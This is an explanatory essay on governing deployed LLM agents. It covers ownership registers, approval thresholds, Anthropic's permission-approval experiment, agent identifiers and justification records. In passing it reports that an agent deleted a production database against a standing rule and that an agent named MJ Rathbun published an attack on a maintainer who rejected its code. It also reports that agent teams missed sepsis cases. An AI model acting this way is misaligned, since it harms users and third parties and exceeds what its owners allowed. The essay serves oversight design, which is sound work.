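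The result could be quite different for a private customer who buys a new agent after that date. Suppose she asks it to sort her family photographs and it deletes them all. She would not have to show that the maker was careless, and a court could treat the deletion as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The court would also have reason to presume a defect if the maker refused to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. The maker could try to rebut the presumption. Unless her country had excluded the defence, it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. If she had a free backup of every photograph, however, she might have no loss to claim for.

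## Naming who answers before the agent is deployed

Crane and Railway argued about who should have done what only after the PocketOS database was gone. A deployer can work out much of this in advance by deciding who will answer for the agent, what the agent may do alone, which actions need a person's approval, and what the other companies owe if something goes wrong.

### The owner and the agent's authority

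Some companies do not know how many agents they run. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. The interviewees described employees without technical training creating thousands of agents. Nearly all the interviewees wanted to start with a register showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. This finding suits Elsayed and Jones's employer, Credo AI, which sells governance software, but it is hard to see how a company could answer for an agent it doesn't know it has.

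IMDA's framework, updated in June 2026, recommends giving each agent a unique identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A named person is the best choice, because a supervising agent cannot answer to anyone and each member of a department may assume that a colleague is watching. That person also needs the power to change the agent's permissions and switch it off. Otherwise they would be as powerless as Vallor and Vierkant's airline clerk.

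An agent can have one accountable owner while several people share the work. IMDA describes an agent system at PwC Singapore that drafts sections of internal reports. A risk team advises on controls, engineers build and monitor the system, and staff check each draft before using it. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight.

The owner then writes down the limits of the agent's authority. For the task at PocketOS, half a page might have been enough:

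- **Owner:** a named engineer, with a named deputy.
- **May do alone:** read and edit code, run tests, change settings in staging.
- **Needs approval:** deleting stored data, or using a credential that the task did not supply.
- **May not do:** change anything in production.

This document alone might not have prevented anything, since the agent said it had broken a standing rule. IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that software enforces, such as removing access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. At PocketOS, that would have meant denying the agent access to any token that worked in production.

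IMDA also says that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. A healthcare worker described a gap in this rule to Elsayed and Jones. An employee who is allowed to see patient records creates an agent with the same access, then shares it with a colleague who is not allowed to see them. The creator has followed the rule, but the colleague can now read the records by asking the agent. An owner therefore has to control who can use the agent as well as what it can access.

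### What the companies owe one another

IMDA divides duties among four groups within the deploying organisation. Leaders decide what agents are for and what data they may use. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report problems. This division would have helped PocketOS decide who should check for stray tokens, but it doesn't assign responsibility for the missing delay at Railway, which is outside the deploying organisation.

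When several companies are involved, it is sensible to give each duty to whoever controls the part it depends on. For example, if an agent must be stoppable, the product maker has to build a stop control that the agent cannot tamper with, the deployer has to decide when to use it, and whoever runs the servers has to reverse what the agent has already done. This covers more of the chain than dividing duties by team, but it is harder to put into practice because suppliers, unlike a manager's colleagues, have to agree to take on the work.

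That agreement belongs in the contract. IMDA suggests terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. To settle who answers for a harm, the contract also needs to specify who investigates and who pays.

A clause on investigations would name the company that leads them, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and list what each company must hand over, such as the model version, standing instructions and action log. Without such a clause, a deployer may need the other companies' goodwill or a court order to learn what its own agent did.

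A payment clause sets how the companies share the cost. Suppose a fault in the product leads an agent to cause $50,000 of harm, and the deployer compensates the victims. If the contract makes the product maker bear 70% of such losses, the deployer recovers $35,000. But if the contract caps the product maker's liability at a year's fees of $2,400, the deployer bears the other $47,600. The victims didn't sign the contract, so it generally doesn't limit what they can claim.

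Small deployers usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms. Where the terms leave gaps, IMDA advises the organisation to reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. The organisation may have to narrow the agent's job, for instance by denying it access to sensitive data.

### When approval carries responsibility

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, so the operators thought it was closed and cut back the cooling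 water.

A person who approves an agent's actions can end up in the same position. They are responsible for an action they approved only if they could see what it would do, had time to judge it, and could have stopped it by refusing. They must also be free to refuse, and they are not if their manager complains whenever the agent has to wait.

Suppose Cursor had asked a PocketOS engineer to approve the deletion. If the request had named the volume and warned that the deletion was permanent, an engineer who approved it without checking would deserve a good deal of the blame. If the request had read only "resolve credential mismatch", the engineer would have been a crumple zone, blamed for a deletion the request didn't mention. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests asking approvers for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. It also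 recommends monitoring how quickly approvers respond and how often they overrule the agent.

### How many requests one person can judge

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Careful users could also approve this many, because most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

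The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than a person screens each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

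Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects. Real users may well do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The same company's users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans contain more to disagree with than single commands do, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but people seem to examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

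The approver also doesn't have enough time to check every request properly. Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day and the approver spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to find out which database an ID refers to. If only 20 requests reached the approver, the same total time would allow ten minutes for each, enough to look up the ID and ask a colleague.

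To get there, the deployer has to keep 380 of the 400 requests away from the approver. It can block some actions outright, confine others to a sandbox, and let the rest go ahead under a standing permission. The threshold for approval then matters as much as the approver's care. Suppose 80% of the dangerous actions are among the 20 requests, and an approver with ten minutes catches 60% of those. The approver then stops 48% of all the dangerous actions, compared with 13.6% in the experiment. If the threshold lets most of them through and only 20% reach the approver, the figure falls to 12%, slightly below the experiment's result despite the careful reviewing.

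IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything else the user chooses. Irreversibility is the most practical test because an engineer can apply it in advance, without predicting what the agent will do. The deployer can also shorten the approval queue by making more actions reversible. If every deletion were delayed by 48 hours, for example, deleting a volume could be undone during that time, and it might not need approval if someone checked the pending deletions each day.

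Nobody approves the individual actions below the threshold, so the owner has to answer for where they set it. A deployer that relies on a classifier has to answer for that choice too, since the classifier in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Naming a safety lead in a team of agents

Responsibility can also be lost among the agents themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

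In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the 95% target. Even with perfect choices, that costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to miss at least one goal, and the researchers measured how many sepsis cases each program caught.

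Teams generally caught fewer than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, with the goals of attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

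The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
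|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This problem is familiar in human organisations, where people can easily neglect a duty that everyone shares.

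Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to search the transcripts for the reason. In the sepsis task, agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, and for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. The researchers did not control the behaviours directly, so these shares do not prove causation. The link was much weaker in the news task.

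The averages also hide large differences between models. In the sepsis task, a safety lead improved Mythos Preview's score by 79 points but made almost no difference to Opus 4.1. The study is good evidence that naming a lead can help a great deal, but it covered only Claude models and two main tasks, so a deployer would need to test whether it helps its own agents.

A safety lead of this kind also cannot replace a human owner, because nobody can hold it accountable. The sepsis task needed an owner because its two goals were incompatible and somebody had to decide how many missed cases were worth the savings. A hospital should not leave that decision to whichever agent happens to detect the conflict.

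### An agent whose owner nobody could find

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people set up their own agents. The agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and the software developer Willison (2026) noted that it replied to the rejection with a link to the article.

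Nobody came forward as the agent's owner, so Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction or for the agent's instructions. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw about the dispute took the agent's side. The agent's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub showed that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but the record could not show who had set it up or what they had told it.

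He contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, whose coverage of the story included quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to criticise.

The agent's operator eventually wrote to him anonymously, describing the agent as a social experiment. The operator claimed they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and had answered most of the agent's reports in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

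No one can check any of this. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. He argues that the danger to other people is much the same in each case. It does affect blame, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise. But the operator owed him an answer either way, because they had set up an agent that could publish articles and told it not to ask before responding.

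The anonymous message gave Shambaugh an explanation of sorts, but it fell well short of accountability in Bovens's sense because nobody could properly question the operator or impose any consequence. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it became inactive on GitHub.

### Identifiers and signed delegation

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that require platforms to enforce this. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues had already suggested giving agents identifiers and linking them, where necessary, to a legally accountable person or company. An identifier would work rather like a car's number plate, which doesn't display the owner's name but lets the authorities find it.

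An identifier alone does not show what the owner allowed. Tobin South and colleagues address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by extending the technology behind "log in with Google" buttons. Their scheme relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. In outline, it works as follows:

1. An identity provider confirms who the user is.
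2. The agent receives an identity of its own, so that it does not have to pose as the user.
3. The user signs a delegation stating what this agent may do on their behalf and for how long.
4. A website that receives a request from the agent checks the signature and the limits before it complies.

The delegation puts the owner's written limit in a form that other companies' computers can enforce. If the PocketOS agent had needed a delegation to use Railway, and that delegation had covered only web domains, Railway's server could have rejected the request to delete the volume.

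Parts of this already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can confirm that they came from that product, but the signature does not identify the user behind them.

Signed delegation would have helped Shambaugh only if GitHub had required it. An operator with something to hide will not volunteer an identifier, and can run an open-weight model on a private computer without any company's permission. Platforms would have to turn away agents without an identifier, which requires telling agents from people, and that is getting harder.

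The main objection to giving every agent an identifier that leads to its owner is privacy, because somebody could use it to compile a record of what that person reads, buys and writes. Such a record would be dangerous for a dissident or a whistleblower, and unwelcome to most other people. Even Shambaugh, who had better reason than most to want the operator's name, chose not to publish the clues he had found because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

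One compromise is to show each website only a code unique to that site, while the identity provider keeps the owner's name and releases it under a court order. This prevents websites from pooling their records. But the provider then holds a list that hackers and governments would want, and in some countries a court order is little protection.

The risk is easier to justify for some actions than for others. An agent that only reads public web pages does little that anyone must answer for, so it could remain anonymous. When an agent publishes accusations against a named person, moves money or changes someone else's system, the people affected need a way to reach its owner, even if they never learn the owner's name.

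## What an ethical justification for a key decision must contain

Naming an owner establishes who must answer for an agent's decisions, but the owner still needs a justification to give. The action log rarely contains one, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

A customer in an EU country owes her electricity supplier €640. On 3 March she writes to the supplier's LLM agent, which handles hardship requests, and asks to pay in eight monthly instalments of €80 because her employer has cut her hours. She mentions that her husband uses an oxygen concentrator, a mains-powered machine that helps him breathe. The agent finds that two earlier payment plans failed in the past year. The supplier's rule 7 forbids it to offer a third, so it refuses and asks her to pay in full within 14 days. If she doesn't, the billing system will start the disconnection process. The agent overlooks rule 12, under which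 a member of the hardship team must review any account with medical equipment at the address before the supplier moves towards disconnection.

The log would contain the customer's message, the account lookup and the refusal, but it would not show whether the agent gave any weight to the oxygen concentrator or why anyone should think the refusal acceptable. The owner needs a justification that covers both. Checking whether the reasons in it produced the decision requires separate tests.

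### Which decisions need a justification

Most of an agent's choices need no ethical justification, because nobody will ask why it opened one file before another. A deployer can reasonably require a full record when a decision meets any one of four conditions:

- It would be hard to reverse.
- It could seriously harm someone's health, safety, finances, rights or reputation.
- It goes beyond the authority that the owner gave the agent for routine work.
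- It involves a choice between conflicting duties.

The refusal meets all four. Rule 12 reserves the case for a person, and the supplier's duty to collect debts conflicts with its duty to protect people who depend on electricity. The refusal can also cause irreversible harm, even though an employee could grant the plan the next day, because it starts a countdown to a disconnection that would cut off a man's oxygen. The test therefore has to cover whatever will happen automatically after the decision.

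A deployer can choose how serious a harm must be before a decision needs a record. Suppose the agent settles 1,000 requests a day. If any refusal counts as serious harm, 300 decisions might need a record, but if only threats to health or home count, 20 might. A low threshold gives reviewers more work and copies private details about illness and debt into more files. But a high one misses harm that builds up. Refusing to waive one €15 late fee does little harm, but 10,000 such refusals can hurt many poor households. A high threshold also requires someone to guess in advance which harms will turn out to be serious.

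An agent can easily write 300 records a day, but it is hard to find people to read them. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for writing a record and a higher one for sending it to a reviewer, who also reads a random sample of the rest.

It also matters who applies the test, because an agent that overlooks the oxygen concentrator will probably also overlook the need for a record. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that before every consequential action, the agent check its plan against rules for the organisation, the workflow, the agent itself and the situation, and then proceed, change the plan or ask a person. They argue that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than as an external filter, but concede that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Ordinary software should therefore require a record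 for anything it can recognise, such as a refusal, a deletion or the word "oxygen" in a message. The agent can add cases that the software would miss, especially conflicts between duties.

### What the law already requires

Courts have long judged whether public authorities' reasons are adequate. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and the courts' view of fairness often require them. *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) concerned a planning inspector's decision to let a woman in poor health keep her mobile home on protected land. The House of Lords held that reasons can be brief, but they must let the reader understand why the inspector made the decision and what the inspector concluded on the main disputed issues. In the hardship case, the oxygen concentrator is the main issue, so a record that omitted it would be inadequate, however long it was.

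Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, and the agency's lawyers cannot substitute better ones later. The rule suits LLM agents well, because a model can write a new justification for almost anything within seconds of a complaint. *Janus* (2026) describes a way to enforce the rule in software, where the system holds an action, such as a payment, until it has safely stored the record of the decision that permits it.

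These rules bind public bodies but usually not a private electricity supplier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the result. Other articles give her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

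Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision entitles people to an explanation of their own case. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to learn, in terms a non-specialist could follow, how the system had actually used their data to reach its result, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough.

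Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but a supplier could argue that its agent only counted failed payment plans, so the customer might do better to rely on the GDPR.

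Both EU rights are mainly rights to an explanation. A supplier could satisfy them by telling the customer that its agent refuses everyone with two failed plans, without showing that this is a good way to treat people. A justification has to defend the rule as well as report it.

### The parts of the record

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six roles in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) repeats his example. Harry was born in Bermuda (the grounds), so presumably (the qualifier) he is a British subject (the claim). The warrant, which people often leave unstated, is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim: someone born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing is the law that makes this true. The rebuttal is an exception that would defeat the claim, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

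In the hardship case, the claim is that the supplier should refuse the plan, and the grounds are the two failed plans. The warrant is rule 7, and its backing might be evidence that third plans seldom succeed. This layout shows that the argument is missing a rebuttal, namely that the refusal should not stand without review if somebody at the address depends on medical equipment.

Toulmin was describing arguments in general. The record of an organisation's decision needs further entries, because somebody must have had the power to make the decision and other people have to live with the result. TRACE, a schema published in July 2026, defines a fixed set of fields for such records that software can check. It covers Toulmin's roles well but has no separate field for several things a reviewer of an ethical decision would want.

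| Part of the record | What it has to contain | Toulmin's role | Field in Chang and Chang's schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the agent will do, and what follows automatically | Claim | `claim_text` |
| Authority | The rule or permission that lets the agent decide | None | None of its own |
| Facts | Each fact that matters, with its source | Grounds | `premises`, `evidence`, `source_credibility` |
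| Rule or value | What makes those facts a reason for this decision | Warrant | `warrants`, `value_frame` |
| Alternatives | The other options, and why the agent rejected them | None | None of its own |
| People affected | Everyone with something to lose, including people who made no request | None | None of its own |
| Strongest objection | The best case against the decision, and the reply | Rebuttal | `defeaters`, `counter_reasons` |
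| Uncertainty | What nobody knows yet, and what would change the decision | Qualifier | `missing` |
| Approver | Who agreed, what they saw, and whether they could refuse | None | None of its own |

Chang and Chang deliberately separate authority from the verdict. A TRACE verdict concerns only whether the reasons support the claim, and whoever acts on it has to decide under their own policy whether the action may go ahead. Two organisations could then treat the same record differently if one had more to lose. The separation is sensible, but it means a deployer has to add the missing entries itself.

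The schema also labels each role with its source. For a warrant, the label shows whether the agent stated it, the agent supplied it when asked, or an evaluator had to reconstruct it. If an employee added rule 12 to the record after a complaint, the label would show that.

A TRACE verdict can also be "defer", in which case the record must specify the missing evidence. In an invented flood rescue, a prediction service gives a boat a score of 0.92 for reaching stranded residents through a short channel. But the conditions are unlike those the service has data on, and its support score is only 0.28. The trip is deferred until a drone can inspect the channel. The drone finds an obstruction, so the boat takes a longer route. The supplier's agent could similarly have asked how long the oxygen concentrator runs on a battery.

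Chang and Chang present a design but no performance results. They leave to future work an experiment comparing an agent that uses these records with an otherwise identical one that does not. They also warn that automatic checks can establish only that the fields are consistent, so an agent that made up its evidence could still pass.

### Two records of the refusal

The supplier's agent might produce either of these records.

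| Part | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse the payment plan. | Refuse the eight-month plan. Pause the 14-day deadline and disconnection. The hardship team will propose other terms by 10 March. |
| Authority | Company policy. | Rule 7 lets the agent refuse a third plan. Rule 12 requires a person to review the account. |
| Facts | The customer has a poor payment history. | She owes €640 (billing system, 3 March). Plans failed in June and November (account history). Her hours are down and her husband uses an oxygen concentrator (her message; nobody has checked). |
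| Rule or value | Fairness to all customers. | Rule 7 exists to stop debts growing under plans that keep failing. Rule 12 puts health before prompt payment. |
| Alternatives | The agent considered all options. | Granting the plan: rule 7 forbids it. Demanding payment in 14 days: this could lead to disconnection. |
| People affected | The customer. | The customer; her husband; other customers, who help to cover unpaid debts through their bills. |
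| Strongest objection | None. | The earlier plans may have failed because she earns too little, and refusing a third won't change that. The hardship team can offer smaller instalments. |
| Uncertainty | High confidence. | Nobody knows whether the machine has a battery. Assume that it has none. |
| Approver | Not required. | M. Duarte, hardship adviser, who read her message and had the power to grant the plan. |

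Parts of the first record are true, but a reviewer can check hardly any of it. The same text would fit almost any refused customer, which is a quick test for an empty justification. A rule already bars American lenders from explaining a credit refusal this way. They must give specific reasons, and citing their internal standards or policies is not enough.

The second record takes about a minute to read. It also records a different decision, because the supplier has now stopped the countdown. An agent that has to state the strongest objection to a refusal, and reply to it, is very unlikely to overlook the risk to a man's oxygen supply. This is the best argument for writing the record before acting, since a justification written afterwards can only defend what has already happened.

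The customer needs to know only that her power will stay on, why the supplier refused the plan, who will contact her and how to object. The full record, including the table, is for the people who have to judge the decision.

### By whose ethics

A reviewer could accept every fact in the second record and still think the decision wrong, perhaps because rule 7 is too harsh. Reviewers therefore need to know which standard they are applying.

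The law has the strongest claim to come first because it is public, courts can enforce it, and in a democracy the customer has some say in it. EU law requires member states to protect vulnerable electricity customers from disconnection, and allows them to consider critical dependence on electrical equipment for health reasons when deciding who is vulnerable. But the law often sets only a minimum. It may forbid disconnection without determining whether the supplier should accept €80 a month.

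The deployer's policy can settle that kind of detail. It treats similar customers alike, and the deployer has to answer for it. Nobody at the company chose the agent's own moral views, which is a good reason to make the agent follow policy instead. But the company wrote the policy partly to protect its own income, so some of the rules may be unfair. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent followed the rules will not find this out.

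Developers also publish principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These principles can protect people from a careless deployer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give users basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the deployer has restricted what it may discuss. The principles also help people predict what a model will do, because developers train their models on them. But a developer in California knows nothing about this household, and the customer may not even know which company made the model.

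In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A reviewer applies this standard by comparing the objections each affected person could raise. The husband's objection to losing his oxygen is far stronger than the supplier's objection to waiting for €640, so the pause is easy to justify. The eight-month plan is less clear, because the customer might reasonably accept other terms. The standard requires someone to consider the decision from her side, which none of the other standards guarantees. It doesn't require her to be happy with the result, since she may reject a fair offer out of anger or fear.

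The agent should not choose among these standards case by case. The law and the developer's principles can limit what it does, and within those limits it can follow the deployer's policy in ordinary cases. Reviewers can then use Scanlon's standard to judge the policy. If a rule seems unfair to the people it affects, the agent should pass the case to a person and the owner should reconsider the rule.

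Telling an agent to reason from a single ethical theory also seems unwise. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* reports that restricting a model to one framework lowered its accuracy on moral questions by 7 percentage points. Models also differ in how well they can use a given theory.

### A scoring sheet for two reviewers

Chang and Chang propose scoring an argument on separate questions instead of giving it one overall mark. A short score sheet for the adequate record might look like this, where 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means no.

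| Question | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear what the agent decided and what follows? | 2 | 2 |
| Does every important fact have a source? | 2 | 2 |
| Do the rules cover this case? | 2 | 2 |
| Did the agent consider the realistic alternatives? | 2 | 1 |
| Does the record answer the strongest objection? | 2 | 1 |
| Does it admit what nobody knows? | 2 | 2 |
| Could the people affected reasonably accept the reasons? | 2 | 0 |
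| **Total** | **14** | **10** |

Reviewer A thinks a week's wait is fair if the power stays on. Reviewer B thinks the agent should have suggested smaller instalments straight away, and that it is unfair to hold failed plans against someone whose income fell. They agree about the facts, so more evidence about the account would not resolve their disagreement. Reviewer B's main complaint is about rule 7, so it should go to whoever can change that rule.

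Averaging the two totals to 12 would hide all this. A total can also let good marks for clarity make up for a serious failure. Chang and Chang address this by applying pass-or-fail checks before scoring. The supplier could likewise reject any record that gives no source for a decisive fact, whatever its total.

Reviewers are likely to agree more often on narrow questions. In *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, two experts separately judged whether models' answers met specific criteria written by another expert. Their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they were only checking answers against set criteria, while the last question on the sheet asks for a moral judgement, on which two careful people may never agree.

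### How well models reason about moral cases

*MoReBench* also provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether a model could write a good record. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, covering what good reasoning about each should include or avoid. The reasoning traces of 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, on average, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives a lower figure, 41.5%, but the results for the individual models average 47.9%.)

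Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this assessment is too pessimistic. They had models write the criteria, as the experts had done, and found that three frontier models covered 83.6–89.0% of what the experts had listed. They also had models rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that seemed too specific, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first result is good evidence that models can list the relevant considerations, but weaker evidence of skill, because Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second result is harder to interpret, since broader criteria are easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning, and that a model might still do badly when it has to notice for itself what matters. A current model asked about oxygen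 concentrators would surely mention the danger of a power cut, but the agent in the hardship case was looking up payment plans and failed to notice that danger.

The evidence on consistency is mixed. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario appeared in two wordings, each model reached the same verdict on at least 90% of the pairs. The models agreed with one another on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, though Madur had selected these because the models disagreed on them.

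Madur also compared each model's answers with its reasoning mode on and off. The verdict changed in 1–9% of scenarios, but the ethical theory given as its basis changed in 9–19%. A label such as "utilitarian" in a record therefore deserves little weight.

Changing a story's point of view can affect a model's moral verdict more than changing its wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 scenarios in 11 ways and gave them to four models. Minor edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the scenario was repeated without edits. Changing the point of view changed 24.3%. A supplier could test for this by giving its agent the same hardship request twice, once in the customer's words and once as an employee's summary.

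*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 gave decisive answers to basic scenarios but often reversed them when the researchers added emotional details or consequences. An agent should change its answer when it learns that a customer uses an oxygen concentrator, but not just because one customer describes her troubles more movingly than another.

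Pressure from other people is a clearer problem. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o gave in to social pressure in 15.3% of moral cases when the pressure favoured the benchmark's answer and in 13.1% when it opposed that answer. On factual questions the figures were 20.9% and 6.4%, so GPT-4o resisted bad pressure much better there. Before any pressure, the nine models' moral answers matched the benchmark only about half the time, which suggests that some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. Even so, a customer who insists that "everyone else gets a plan" should not get a better result than one who asks politely.

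*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) asked models to reason within one ethical theory about variations of the same scenario, and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons. That is the worst result from three fairly small open-weight models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current ones, but it matters to a deployer that runs a small model on its own computers to save money.

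### Cheap reasons and ticked boxes

A sceptic could say that records like these prove nothing, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for any decision. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) follows Haas and colleagues in calling this the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence of imitation, finding that 13 models gave nearly the same mix of types of moral reasoning across six very different dilemmas.

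Training a model to argue well does not solve the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model by rewarding the arguments the model itself judged best. The trained model used more words like "must" and "should". When the researchers swapped the order of the options on difficult cases, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3% before training. But it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A deployer that rewarded its agent for persuasive records could easily make the same mistake.

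Polished writing also makes errors harder to find. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare checking professional-sounding AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photo. Reviewers can protect themselves by checking the evidence before reading the agent's argument, because an invented date won't match the billing records, however well the agent writes about fairness. In the hardship case, they would first open the account history, confirm the dates of the failed plans and read the customer's message.

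Even a reason that takes little effort to produce can be useful, because it commits the organisation that gives it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If an electricity supplier pauses a disconnection because a customer's husband needs an oxygen concentrator, the next customer with a similar machine can ask for the same treatment. The supplier then has to agree or explain the difference. The commitment holds whether or not the agent meant what it wrote, but only if someone can compare the records.

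The other common objection is that the duty will turn into box-ticking. This is a serious risk, and it predates LLM agents. American lenders can use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, and in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned them not to tick the closest reason when it was not the real one. An agent can fill in nine boxes much faster than a loan officer, and it won't object if the form is pointless.

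A deployer can check for this by looking at whether writing or reviewing the records ever changes a decision. Suppose the supplier's agent writes 600 full records in a month, never changes its plan while writing one, and has no decisions overturned by reviewers. Either the agent is remarkably good, or it and the reviewers are treating the records as a formality. To find out which, the supplier can add a few invented requests, such as one from a customer who mentions a dialysis machine halfway through a long complaint about her bill, and check whether the machine appears in the record.

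## Keeping a record that outsiders can trust

If the hardship customer challenges the refusal, she must rely on records the supplier wrote and stores. Somebody at the supplier could have changed them after her complaint, or the software could have left out something important when it recorded the decision. Later changes are fairly easy to detect, but falsehoods and omissions in the original record are harder to catch, and most agent products give outsiders no way to detect them.

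### Five conditions

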